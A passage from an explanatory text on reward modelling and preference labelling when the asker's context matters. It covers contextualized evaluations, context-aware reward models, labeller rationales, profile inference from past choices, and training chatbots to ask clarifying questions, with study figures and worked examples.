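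The rule is also easier to change than the data. If every labeller assumed a layperson was asking, the old labels contain nothing about clinicians, and a developer who accepts the pharmacist's objection has to pay for new ones. A more cautious developer could have labellers judge some of the pairs twice, once for a layperson and once for a clinician, and keep both verdicts. The rule would still specify the asker each time, so labellers would not have to guess who was asking, and the developer could change the policy later without starting again.

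## Evaluators who were told about the user

Labelling a pair twice, once for a layperson and once for a clinician, is worthwhile only if the two labels sometimes differ. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether facts about the user change how people and AI judges evaluate responses to ordinary chatbot queries. They wanted to rank chatbots, not train a reward model, but the people did the same task as labellers.

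### Inventing a user for each query

The researchers started with 3,580 queries from five benchmarks. GPT-4o classified 76% of them as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", which doesn't name the league. The researchers then kept the 1,881 queries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all judged to need context.

The context consists of questions a chatbot could have asked before replying, each with a set of possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question is whether the user has high blood pressure. For "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", one is about the user's background in biology, with answers from none to medical professional. These details are much like the missing fact in the ibuprofen question. Other questions are about age, country or budget, or about the preferred length and format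 of the answer.

One of the three models, picked at random, supplied the list for each query. The researchers kept only the questions that all three considered important, which left an average of 9.3 per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user.

For 154 queries, 251 people reviewed the lists, with three people per query. By majority vote, they judged about 76% of the questions important, and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. They did not review the combinations of answers that GPT-4o picked from these sets.

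The experiment had three conditions:

- **No context.** The models answer the bare query, and the evaluator sees only the query and the answers.
- **Context for the evaluator only.** The models answer the bare query, but the evaluator reads the facts about the user before judging.
- **Context for both.** The models also receive the facts and can adapt their answers.

Only the second condition could reveal a preference reversal, because the third also changes the answers.

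Evaluators compared three pairs of models, each with neighbouring ranks on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in 2024. For each pair and condition, three labellers judged each of 100 queries, giving 2,700 ratings in total. Five AI judges, none of them from the pair being compared, judged all 1,881 queries.

### Small gains in agreement for people

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of evaluators who sided with the most common verdict on each query:

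| Models compared | People: no context | Evaluator only | Both | AI judges: no context | Evaluator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

All six gains for AI judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was. That was the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% for Claude and Llama when the models also had the context. In a July 2025 summary for their institute's website, Malaviya and colleagues wrote that context significantly improved agreement among both people and AI judges, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The human gains may still be real, since all six are positive and 100 queries per pair is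 a small sample.

The measure also makes agreement look higher than it is. Three people who each tossed a coin to choose between the two answers would score 75%, or about 69% if each also called a tie one time in ten. The 73% agreement between pairs of labellers that Ouyang and colleagues reported would be about 86% on this measure.

Going by the published percentages, all three labellers gave the same verdict on 26% of queries without context, 31% when they had the context, and 36% when the models had it as well. Three labellers choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time. The models in each pair were so closely matched that many of the comparisons probably had no clear winner. Context didn't increase disagreement, unlike the longer passages given to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's labellers, but most of the disagreement remained.

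### Verdicts that changed when the answers did

The comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash shows how differently people and AI judges responded. The table gives majority verdicts:

| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o won | Gemini won | Tie | AI judges: GPT-4o won | Gemini won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 11% | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Evaluators only | 41% | 51% | 9% | 54% | 46% | 0% |
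| Evaluators and models | 53% | 33% | 14% | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The AI judges switched their preference from Gemini to GPT-4o as soon as they had the context. Human evaluators' verdicts hardly changed until the models had the context too. Gemini's original lead among human evaluators was only 40 wins to 33, a gap that two equally good models could easily produce by chance.

The other two pairs followed a similar pattern. Giving context only to the evaluators never changed which model people preferred overall, but it changed the AI judges' favourite in both pairs. Claude's original lead over Llama was only 0.3 points, though. When the models also had the context, people switched from Jamba to Gemma.

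The human evaluators were comparing different answers by the time they switched to GPT-4o, so the switch is not a preference reversal. GPT-4o had apparently made better use of the facts.

Stable totals don't rule out reversals on individual queries, because reversals in opposite directions could cancel out across 100 queries. If some users were experts and others beginners, context could make labellers choose the technical answer more often for the experts and less often for the beginners, with no change in either model's total. The experiment could not detect such reversals because each query came with only one invented user, so nobody judged the same two answers for two different users.

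Context also changed the reasons evaluators gave. GPT-4o sorted their written justifications into surface criteria, such as style, tone and length, and content criteria, such as correctness and relevance. Surface criteria were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when evaluators had context. But meeting the user's stated needs counted as a content criterion, and evaluators without context had no stated needs to mention. Some of the shift may therefore come from how the categories were defined.

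### The user that default answers suit

When a chatbot knows nothing about the user, its answer still suits some people better than others. To find out which people, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 queries for each of 12 attributes, such as expertise, age and income. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user.

The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also suited Western users, people on middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Such a chatbot would probably give the plain answer to the ibuprofen question, even though no one had decided that it should.

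The evidence for this from human raters is limited. They rated answers to 25 queries for each of three attributes, and their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. They didn't rate expertise, the attribute that matters most for the medicine question.

Later work supports part of this finding. *LUCid* (2026) found that models without information about the user mostly gave US- or Western-centred answers to questions that depend on location. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), Wang and Suresh gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, 60 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". When the models were instructed to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts assumed US rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Without that instruction, responses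 to English prompts often compared countries or stayed general.

The models thus seem to treat language as a clue to where the user lives, which fails for an immigrant who writes in Chinese about US benefits. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found a less consistent bias in models' metaphors for abstract ideas. Their default metaphors for time and death were closer to the US versions than to some other cultures', but their default metaphors for success were sometimes closer to another culture's.

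### Context as a checklist

The invented context may have created some of the agreement that Malaviya and colleagues measured. AI judges without context only had to decide which answer was better, while those with context were told to check each fact about the user and choose the answer that incorporated more of them. The labellers with context also had to mark which facts each answer incorporated before giving an overall preference. Either the context or the new method of judging that came with it could therefore have raised agreement.

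When the two answers differed in how many facts they took into account, human agreement was 77% to 83%. The paper reports this as a gain of 9 to 15 points, but its baseline repeats the AI judges' figures. The gain over people's own agreement without context is 11 to 13 points. This is consistent with people agreeing more because they were counting the same things.

Checklists can raise agreement even without any facts about the user. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) had an AI model write a checklist for each request and gave the lists to people scoring answers, whose agreement rose from 0.194 to 0.256. *CheckEval* (2025) reports that breaking criteria into yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among AI judges by 0.45. To separate the effect of the checklist from that of the facts about the user, Malaviya and colleagues would have needed another group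 of evaluators with a checklist drawn from the query alone.

Extra text alone is a less likely explanation, at least for AI judges. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant context hardly affected most AI judges of safety. Relevant context helped them consistently on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another.

A checklist is a fair test if it contains what the user needs. A nurse may well need to know which blood values to monitor, so an evaluator should check for them. But someone who asks whether coffee is healthy may not care how the reply is formatted. If evaluators only count the items an answer meets, one that follows three invented preferences about length, tone and layout could score higher than one that addresses the user's high blood pressure.

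The users that GPT-4o invented, like the askers that labellers picture, may not reflect how common each kind of user is. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped write the contexts, and they gained the most with the AI judges when models could use those contexts. They may have been better at following instructions, or users they had helped invent may have been easier for them to satisfy.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that tests with invented users may be biased or overstate what models can do. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gives some evidence for this concern, since real users of a personalised research tool found errors that AI judges missed.

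### Tests with newer models

Studies of newer models cover parts of the original experiment, mostly with AI judges. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user described in a profile. People who worked in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles.

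For highly vulnerable users, such as someone with heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support, the average rating fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For the least vulnerable, it stayed about the same or rose slightly. Because the answers were identical and the scoring steps nearly identical, this is a cleaner test of how knowing about the user affects an evaluator's ratings. However, the researchers didn't compare the ratings with human experts' ratings, and an AI judge may give a lower rating when a profile is full of risks, whatever the answer contains.

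In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a preference reversal. They compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o on 100 short programming problems, using AI judges that rated the answers from a particular user's point of view. On the original prompts, which contained no information about the user, GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons when the judges took a beginner's point of view and 88% when they took an advanced developer's. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions with little explanation.

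When the researchers rewrote the prompts to describe the beginner's situation and needs, GPT-5.1 adapted its answers and won 94% of the time. Neutral rewording left its win rate at 8%. As with the earlier models, giving the answering model information about the user could change which model won.

Six graduate students judged 24 comparisons on the original prompts, some involving another pair of models, and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time. The researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed, so this figure probably overstates how often the students and AI judges would agree in general. Agreement was low on another eight comparisons with rewritten prompts, and the researchers call that part of the study inconclusive. The user descriptions also listed what each user wanted from an answer and how much each quality mattered, so the objection about supplying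 the criteria applies here too.

Models that receive facts about a user can also apply them where they shouldn't. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight models pairs of situations in which a user's stated preference should shape only one of the two answers. The models used it in both answers in 71% to 92% of pairs. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 recommends postponing coffee and going to another shop. An evaluator who rewards answers for every fact they use could favour this mistake.

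AI judges have trouble with the opposite mistake. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators notice when an answer misuses what earlier conversations revealed about the user. People recognised 94.4% of the answers that neglected a relevant fact, while the best AI judge recognised 63.9%. The AI judges often noticed that something was wrong but blamed the answer for using an irrelevant fact. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, which suggests that the judges could find the facts but struggled to work out what those facts meant for the answer.

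## A reward model that reads the context

Labellers who judge the ibuprofen comparison once for a layperson and once for a clinician reach opposite verdicts. An ordinary reward model can't learn both, because it receives the same question and answers each time. In 2024 experiments, Pitis and colleagues trained a reward model that also reads a short description of the context, so it can score the same answer differently for different askers. They also proved that such a system's errors come from inferring the wrong context or from misjudging the answers when the context is right. A developer can tackle these two problems separately.

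### Guessing the context and judging the answers

Let G(z) be how much more answer A is worth than answer B in context z, and let p(z) be the share of askers in that context. The true average gap is G = Σ p(z) G(z), where Σ means adding up over all contexts. The reward model has its own estimate g(z) of each gap and its own guess q(z) at each share, so its average is g = Σ q(z) g(z). Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) g(z) splits the error in two:

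G − g = Σ p(z) [G(z) − g(z)] + Σ g(z) [p(z) − q(z)]

Some of these errors may cancel out, but the total can't be larger than if they all pushed in the same direction:

|G − g| ≤ Σ p(z) |G(z) − g(z)| + Σ |g(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

The total error is at most the error in judging the answers given the context plus the error in guessing the context. Judging errors count for more in common contexts, and guessing errors count for more where the model's scores for the answers differ widely.

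On the medicine question, A is worth 2 more than B to a layperson and 9 less to a clinician. If 80% of askers are laypeople and 20% are clinicians, the true average gap is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.2, slightly in favour of B. Suppose a reward model estimates the two gaps as 1.5 and −8, and the share of clinicians as 10%. Its average is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.55, which wrongly favours A. The bound allows an error of up to 0.6 from the estimated gaps and 0.95 from the estimated shares, and the actual error is 0.75. With the right shares, the same model's average would be −0.4, which favours B.

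If the model guesses a single context for a particular asker, the guessing error is the difference between its gap in the true context and its gap in the guessed one. Mistaking a nurse for a layperson gives an error of 9.5 here, the distance from −8 to 1.5. The error would be zero on a question where the gap doesn't depend on who is asking.

A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which response is better, but the context itself is harder to guess. With no context, there is nothing to guess, and all the error comes from judging. At the other extreme, the context could read "The preferred response is B". Judging would then be trivial, but whoever wrote the context would already have had to choose the better response. Pitis and colleagues suspect that useful contexts lie in between, because one description can settle many comparisons. They suggest that developers spend some of their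 labelling budget on recording contexts instead of ranking answers to ambiguous prompts. This only helps if reward models can judge well once they have the context.

### Comparisons that reverse

To test this, they built a dataset in which every comparison comes with two contexts that favour opposite answers. In one example, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamin C and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first is preferred if the criterion is including nutritional facts and history, and the second if it is considering the economic impact on the food industry.

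The dataset gives each context as both a criterion, which names the quality that matters, and a scenario, which describes the asker's situation and leaves the reader to work out what matters. In the scenarios for the pizza essay, one student is finishing a project for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business competition.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, criteria and scenarios. The researchers instructed it to make both answers good and to choose criteria about different qualities instead of direct opposites such as short and detailed. It then checked its own samples and rejected many, leaving 10,167 pairs of contexts for training and 1,000 for testing from about 42,000 prompts. The researchers also judged 100 comparisons of each type without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 97% of those with criteria and 95% of those with scenarios.

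They then took an existing reward model based on Mistral 7B, a small open language model, and trained it further on these reversals and on some ordinary comparisons. Because each pair of answers has both verdicts, a model that ignores the context can only score about 50%. The table shows how often each model matched the dataset's verdict:

| Reward model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
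|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reversals, no context | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Trained on reversals, with context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Before this training, with context | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, with context | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with context | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The first two columns show that a small reward model can learn to reverse its verdict when the context changes. They probably overstate how well it would do in practice, because GPT-4 wrote both the training data and the test data using the same method. The trained model matched GPT-4's verdicts slightly more often than the researchers did, but 100 human judgements are too few to establish a difference.

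The dataset's contexts also reveal much of the answer. A criterion that requires nutritional facts makes the winning essay almost obvious. By contrast, "the user is a nurse" doesn't mention blood values, so a reward model can use that fact only if it has learned what nurses need. The researchers accepted easy comparisons in order to have few ambiguous ones.

Multifaceted Bench is a better guide because another team created it and the model wasn't trained on it. Its contexts are system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Training on reversals raised accuracy there from 67.9% to 78.7%, but the model still got more than a fifth of comparisons wrong even when given the context. This dataset is also synthetic, so neither result shows how well the model would predict a real nurse's choice.

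### Models that overlook the context

Some reward models give the same verdict whatever the context. In one test, Pitis and colleagues added a context that asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed it would mostly disagree with the dataset's original verdicts. Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of them on the benchmark Preference Bench, compared with 88.3% with no context.

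The model trained on reversals did better but was still inconsistent. Its agreement fell from 91.3% to 29.3% on Preference Bench, but only from 77.2% to 51.8% on votes from Chatbot Arena. A complete reversal would have lowered agreement on the Arena votes to about 23%, so the instruction had roughly half its intended effect there. Nobody would use such an instruction in practice, but a model that doesn't reliably follow one this blunt could easily fail to adjust for a remark about the user's job.

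Ordinary preference data may teach this habit. In *DARM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace it to comparisons in which the quality of an answer barely depends on the prompt. If one answer is fluent and the other garbled, a reward model can pick the better one without using the prompt, and after many such examples it learns to largely ignore the prompt. The researchers add a term to the training objective that rewards a stronger statistical link between the prompt and the score for a given answer, which made scoring more accurate in their tests. But a score can depend strongly on the prompt and still move in the wrong direction, so the training data must also show which answer suits which prompt.

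A result from Pitis and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained the same starting model on 40,000 comparisons from the Preference Collection, which come with written criteria. On the matching test set, Preference Bench, models did almost as well without the criteria, so the criteria seldom decide which response wins. This training lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%. Training the starting model instead on about 20,000 reversals mixed with 13,000 ordinary comparisons raised it to 78.7%. Attaching context to comparisons therefore seems to help much less than choosing comparisons in which the context changes the verdict.

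*Lost in the Context* (2025) found that reward models frequently ignore the parts of a context that are relevant to an answer's quality, and that training them to pay more attention to those parts improved them. *LongRM* (2025) found that even leading reward models stop making context-aware judgements when the context is long, though special training largely fixed this. A chatbot with memory may have months of conversation with only one mention of a hospital shift, so a short summary may be more useful to the reward model than the full record.

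Specialist models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested 14 open language models and several specialist reward models on a benchmark for judging answers against supplied text. They did only slightly better than chance, and most favoured shorter answers.

### Context written by the designer

The developer is the simplest source of context. Written guidelines tell labellers what to assume, but with a reward model that reads context, the developer can supply the assumption after labelling. A hospital could add "the user is a clinician" to every comparison its chatbot trains on, and the supplier of a public chatbot could use the same reward model with a different sentence.

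Pitis and colleagues tried this on two existing benchmarks by writing one context for each category of question. For dangerous requests, for example, the context was that the response should refuse to answer in a dangerous way. The trained model's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9% on one benchmark and from 83.8% to 87.1% on the other. These modest gains depend on someone having already sorted the questions into categories. A chatbot developer doesn't know in advance which users are asking for dangerous help, or which of the people asking about ibuprofen are clinicians.

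Chatbot Arena votes have no such categories, so the researchers had GPT-4 propose a likely criterion from the prompt and the two answers. This raised accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the voter had chosen, its criteria raised accuracy to 90.9%.

The difference between 78.1% and 90.9% is an optimistic limit on how much a developer could gain by guessing contexts better, because a criterion written after the vote can partly restate the vote, as "the preferred response is B" would. If the voter chose the longer answer by accident, GPT-4 would still have produced a plausible reason for it.

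### Reasons given by labellers

Labellers can also supply the context by writing down why they chose an answer. HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, includes such comments, and two teams have used them for training.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns labellers' comments into yes-or-no principles. For example, a language model might read a labeller's comment on some code and extract "includes inline comments: no", along with the words that support it. The reward model then receives a prompt, one answer and one principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no".

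This reward model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can recognise correct answers. A Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Part of the advantage came from the researchers choosing a suitable principle for each section of the benchmarks. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. Most of the 7.4-point gain on JudgeBench therefore depended on someone choosing the right context at the time of use.

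How the data was filtered matters for minority contexts. To avoid training on one person's odd opinion, a principle was kept only if every other labeller of the same answer had mentioned something similar, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. A looser filter kept nearly three times as much data but lowered the JudgeBench score to 72.3%, so strictness helped on questions with a correct answer.

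On the medicine question, however, the filter would almost always remove the reason that matters, "suitable for a clinician". With three labellers, at least one pictures a clinician 49% of the time, but all three do only 0.8% of the time.

Most of the reasons also describe the answer but not the person asking. The most common words in the principles that survived the filter were "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". A labeller who writes that the plain ibuprofen answer is clear is being honest, but may mean that it is clear to a patient. To capture that assumption, the form would have to ask for it directly, for instance with "Who did you assume was asking?"

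In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same comments to train judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. GPT-5 first split each labeller's comment into separate points, and another language model matched these one-to-one with the judge's points. Ordinary training rewards the judge whenever it picks the labeller's favourite. The researchers multiplied that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the labeller's, so a correct verdict with unrelated reasons earned nothing.

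One of their examples shows why this could matter. A user wants advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human expert read as a character limit. The expert gave four reasons for choosing the winner, including that the other set exceeds the limit and omits the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same winner but gave none of these reasons. It instead praised the emojis and the winning answer's statement that it was under 100 characters.

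Training the judge on verdicts alone reduced the share of human reasons that it also gave from 25.1% to 21.1%, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37.2%. After verdict-only training, 62% of the judge's points praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. Adding reasons to the training also made the judge more accurate. With them, the larger of two models scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% after verdict-only training.

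Even a capable judge therefore can't determine the reasons from the verdicts. The method also misses whatever the comments leave out. GPT-5 kept only concrete points backed by evidence and dropped general subjective remarks. It might also discard an assumption about the user, since that isn't in either answer. The researchers warn against having AI write the missing reasons, because even the best models they tested recovered only about 40% of the reasons people gave.

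A third approach treats what a labeller leaves out as information. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which features decided their choice and assumed that the others didn't matter. Suppose someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only colour and shape. The method swaps the value of an unmentioned feature, such as weight, between the two mushrooms, keeps the preference the same, and adds the result as a new training example. In simulations, the reward model learned more from the same number of comparisons, and the advantage grew as fewer features mattered.

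The researchers also tested it on 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. Comparing every feature separately took people longer than choosing between whole mushrooms, but describing the important features didn't take significantly longer. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also told participants which features made a mushroom tasty, so people only had to report a rule they had just read, whereas labellers of chatbot answers have to work out their own reasons.

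The assumption about silence would be risky when context is hidden. If a developer recorded the asker as one more feature, a labeller who pictured a patient without realising it wouldn't mention the asker. The method would then create an example in which a clinician also prefers the plain answer.

### Context inferred from earlier choices

A developer can also infer context from a person's past choices instead of asking for it. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented user profiles, each a paragraph describing someone's tastes. One user, for example, likes stories and metaphors, and another wants precise facts without padding. GPT-4 Turbo played each user and chose between the answers in the dataset. The researchers then gave GPT-4 Turbo up to 32 of a user's choices, without the original profile, and had it write a new one. The trained reward model used the new profile to predict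 the user's other choices.

| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Likes stories (profile 3) | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Practical and inclusive (profile 5) | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

On average, 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profile did. For the user who likes stories, the model without a profile was right only 31.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. A reward model that isn't given the context falls back on the preferences it learned in training, so leaving the context out doesn't make it neutral.

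Some profiles are harder to use than others. The fifth user values practicality, inclusion, privacy and humour, and even the true profile predicted only two-thirds of this user's choices. A criterion written for one comparison was far more informative than a profile meant to cover all of them, which fits the trade-off that more specific context makes judging easier but is harder to guess.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from those choices, so real people's profiles may be harder to infer. Real people may also choose less consistently, since the researchers dropped four candidate profiles for which GPT-4's choices depended too much on the order of the answers. The profiles describe lasting tastes, so they would misrepresent a labeller who chose technical answers only because they were picturing nurses.

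Newer work skips the written profile. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a language model some of a new person's choices and have it predict the next one without retraining. They proved that a simplified, one-layer version of such a model can't do this correctly for everyone if it sees only which answer won, even with unlimited examples. The information in the choices depends nonlinearly on the person's tastes, but the model can only recover those tastes with one fixed linear formula.

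Sun and colleagues' proof supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that this is a basic limit of binary choices. If a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, ordinary fitting can recover their tastes from enough varied choices. The obstacle is how the simplified model processes the choices, and larger models may not have this problem.

Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They use a standard psychological model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. If a win for A counts as 1 and a win for B as −1, then in their units

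gap in value = ½ × (average verdict / average response time)

This gives the model a measure of strength that it can use with a linear formula. Sun and colleagues ran simulations with GPT-2, a small language model. Response times raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on people unlike those in its training data, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, on people like those in the data.

They also used records of 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. For people held out of training, accuracy after 16 choices was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without them. Choosing a snack takes little reading, but a labeller comparing two answers about ibuprofen may be slow because the answers are long or because the labeller stopped to wonder who was asking. Neither delay means the answers are close in value.

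Inferring context from choices also raises a privacy problem. If 32 choices reveal most of what a profile contains, a record of choices is sensitive even with the name removed. Someone who keeps choosing detailed answers about kidney disease might be a nurse or might be ill. A written profile at least lets users read and correct what the system has inferred, which they can't do with a list of numbers inside a network. For the medicine question, the reward model needs only one word, "clinician" or "layperson", and a developer can discard the choices that led to it. Context about invented askers, such as a nurse on a ward, needs no personal data.

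### When the guess is wrong

The benefit of reading context depends on how often it leads to the right guess about who is asking. In the medicine example, suppose a chatbot identifies laypeople and clinicians with the same accuracy a and gives each the answer suited to its guess. The average value is then 3.4 + 3.4a. Giving everyone the technical answer averages 5.2, so guessing is better when the chatbot is right more than 53% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the average is 6.46, compared with 6.8 if the chatbot always knew who was asking.

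The mistakes behind that average differ in size. A clinician whom the chatbot takes for a layperson loses 9 points, while a layperson whom it takes for a clinician loses 2. The bound that Pitis and colleagues derived allows for this because it uses the probability of every context, not only the most likely one. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a user is a clinician, the most likely context is "layperson", which favours the plain answer. Weighing both contexts gives 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 for the plain answer and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 for the technical one. A system that writes "layperson" into the context and passes it on discards the 30% chance that the user is a clinician, so it chooses the plain answer even though the technical one has the higher expected score.

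Errors can also build up when a system bases each guess on the one before. *ProgressCompass* (2026) shows this with models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task. Correct context about the current step reduced one model's average error by 77%. When the context instead relied on the model's own estimate of where the previous step had ended, the error fell by only 7%. For a second model, the reductions were much closer, at 78% and 70%. There is a similar risk with a chatbot that keeps updating its guesses about a user. If it wrongly infers early on that a nurse is a layperson and offers only plain answers, the nurse's later choices between those answers may never reveal the mistake.

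## Rewarding a clarifying question by what follows it

A chatbot that mistakes a nurse for a layperson could avoid the error by asking whether the user works in healthcare. Ordinary preference data does little to reward asking. Labellers compare single replies, and a complete answer about ibuprofen looks more helpful than a question. The benefit of the question comes later, in a better answer that the labeller never sees.

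Labellers who tried to imagine the rest of the conversation would have to guess both the user's reply and how well the model would use it. A labeller who already assumes the user is a layperson would see no point in the question.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this kind of labelling is why chatbots often treat an ambiguous request as if it had only one meaning. In May 2024, they asked three chatbots who the highest-paid football player was. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet named soccer players, Gemini named an American football quarterback, and none asked which sport the user meant.

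### Playing out the conversation

Their solution is to let the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone judges it. They call the resulting labels double-turn preferences, and collect them in five steps:

1. Several people make the same request but want different answers.
2. The model writes candidate replies, which can be direct answers or clarifying questions.
3. Each person replies to each clarifying question, and the model then answers that person.
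4. A clarifying question scores the share of people who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer scores the share who wanted that answer.
5. The reply with the higher score wins, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

If one person means soccer and another means American football, naming Cristiano Ronaldo is right for only one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers both people correctly. Asking whether they mean this year probably leads to the same answer for both, so it also scores 0.5, and the tie goes to answering directly.

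Human labellers could follow these steps, but Zhang and colleagues used simulation instead. They started with questions that people had typed into Google, for which several annotators had each picked an answer. For each distinct answer, they created a simulated user who wanted that answer. A language model wrote the user's replies, given the original question, the clarifying question and the wanted answer. The model being trained wrote six candidate clarifying questions for each original question, and learned from pairs of better and worse candidates through direct preference optimisation.

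The test used 1,960 search questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had 3.7 accepted answers on average. GPT-4 played the users. An exchange counted as a failure if GPT-4 found no sensible reply to the clarifying question or gave the answer away. The table shows answer F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the accepted answers it found.

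| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. It and the double-turn method scored the same candidate questions, so the last two rows differ only in the scoring method. For Llama 3, training with the ordinary reward model made the questions slightly less useful, while training on double-turn preferences raised F1 by 5 points.

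Part of that advantage may be because the double-turn method scored candidates against the accepted answers to questions like those in the test, while the ordinary reward model had learned from general chat.

The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Questions with a single accepted answer have no hidden intent to discover, yet Llama 3's F1 on them rose from 31.2 with direct answers to 42.9 with double-turn training, so the user's reply must have helped in some other way. A simulated user who knows the answer can hint at it, which someone who really wants to know the answer can't do. Double-turn training may have rewarded questions that draw out such hints, since its lead over the ordinary reward model was larger on unambiguous questions (42.9 against 36.2) than on ambiguous ones (31.7 against 26.7). The 5-point lead on ambiguous questions is therefore the more relevant result,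 though hints could have contributed to it too.

### Choosing whether to ask

All the asking models in that table ask every time, which would soon annoy users. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could choose whether to ask, by including a direct answer as a candidate alongside the six clarifying questions. The Llama 3 version asked about 57% of the time and had an F1 of 29.1, better than always answering directly (24.8) but much worse than always asking (36.5).

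It had only modest skill at choosing. The researchers compared the Llama 2 version with one that asked equally often but at random:

| How the model chose | Matched human labels of ambiguity | Answered directly when it should | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.1% | 55.4% | 23.4 |
| Double-turn training | 53.7% | 61.9% | 24.3 |
| Separate ambiguity detector | 59.0% | 57.7% | 23.9 |

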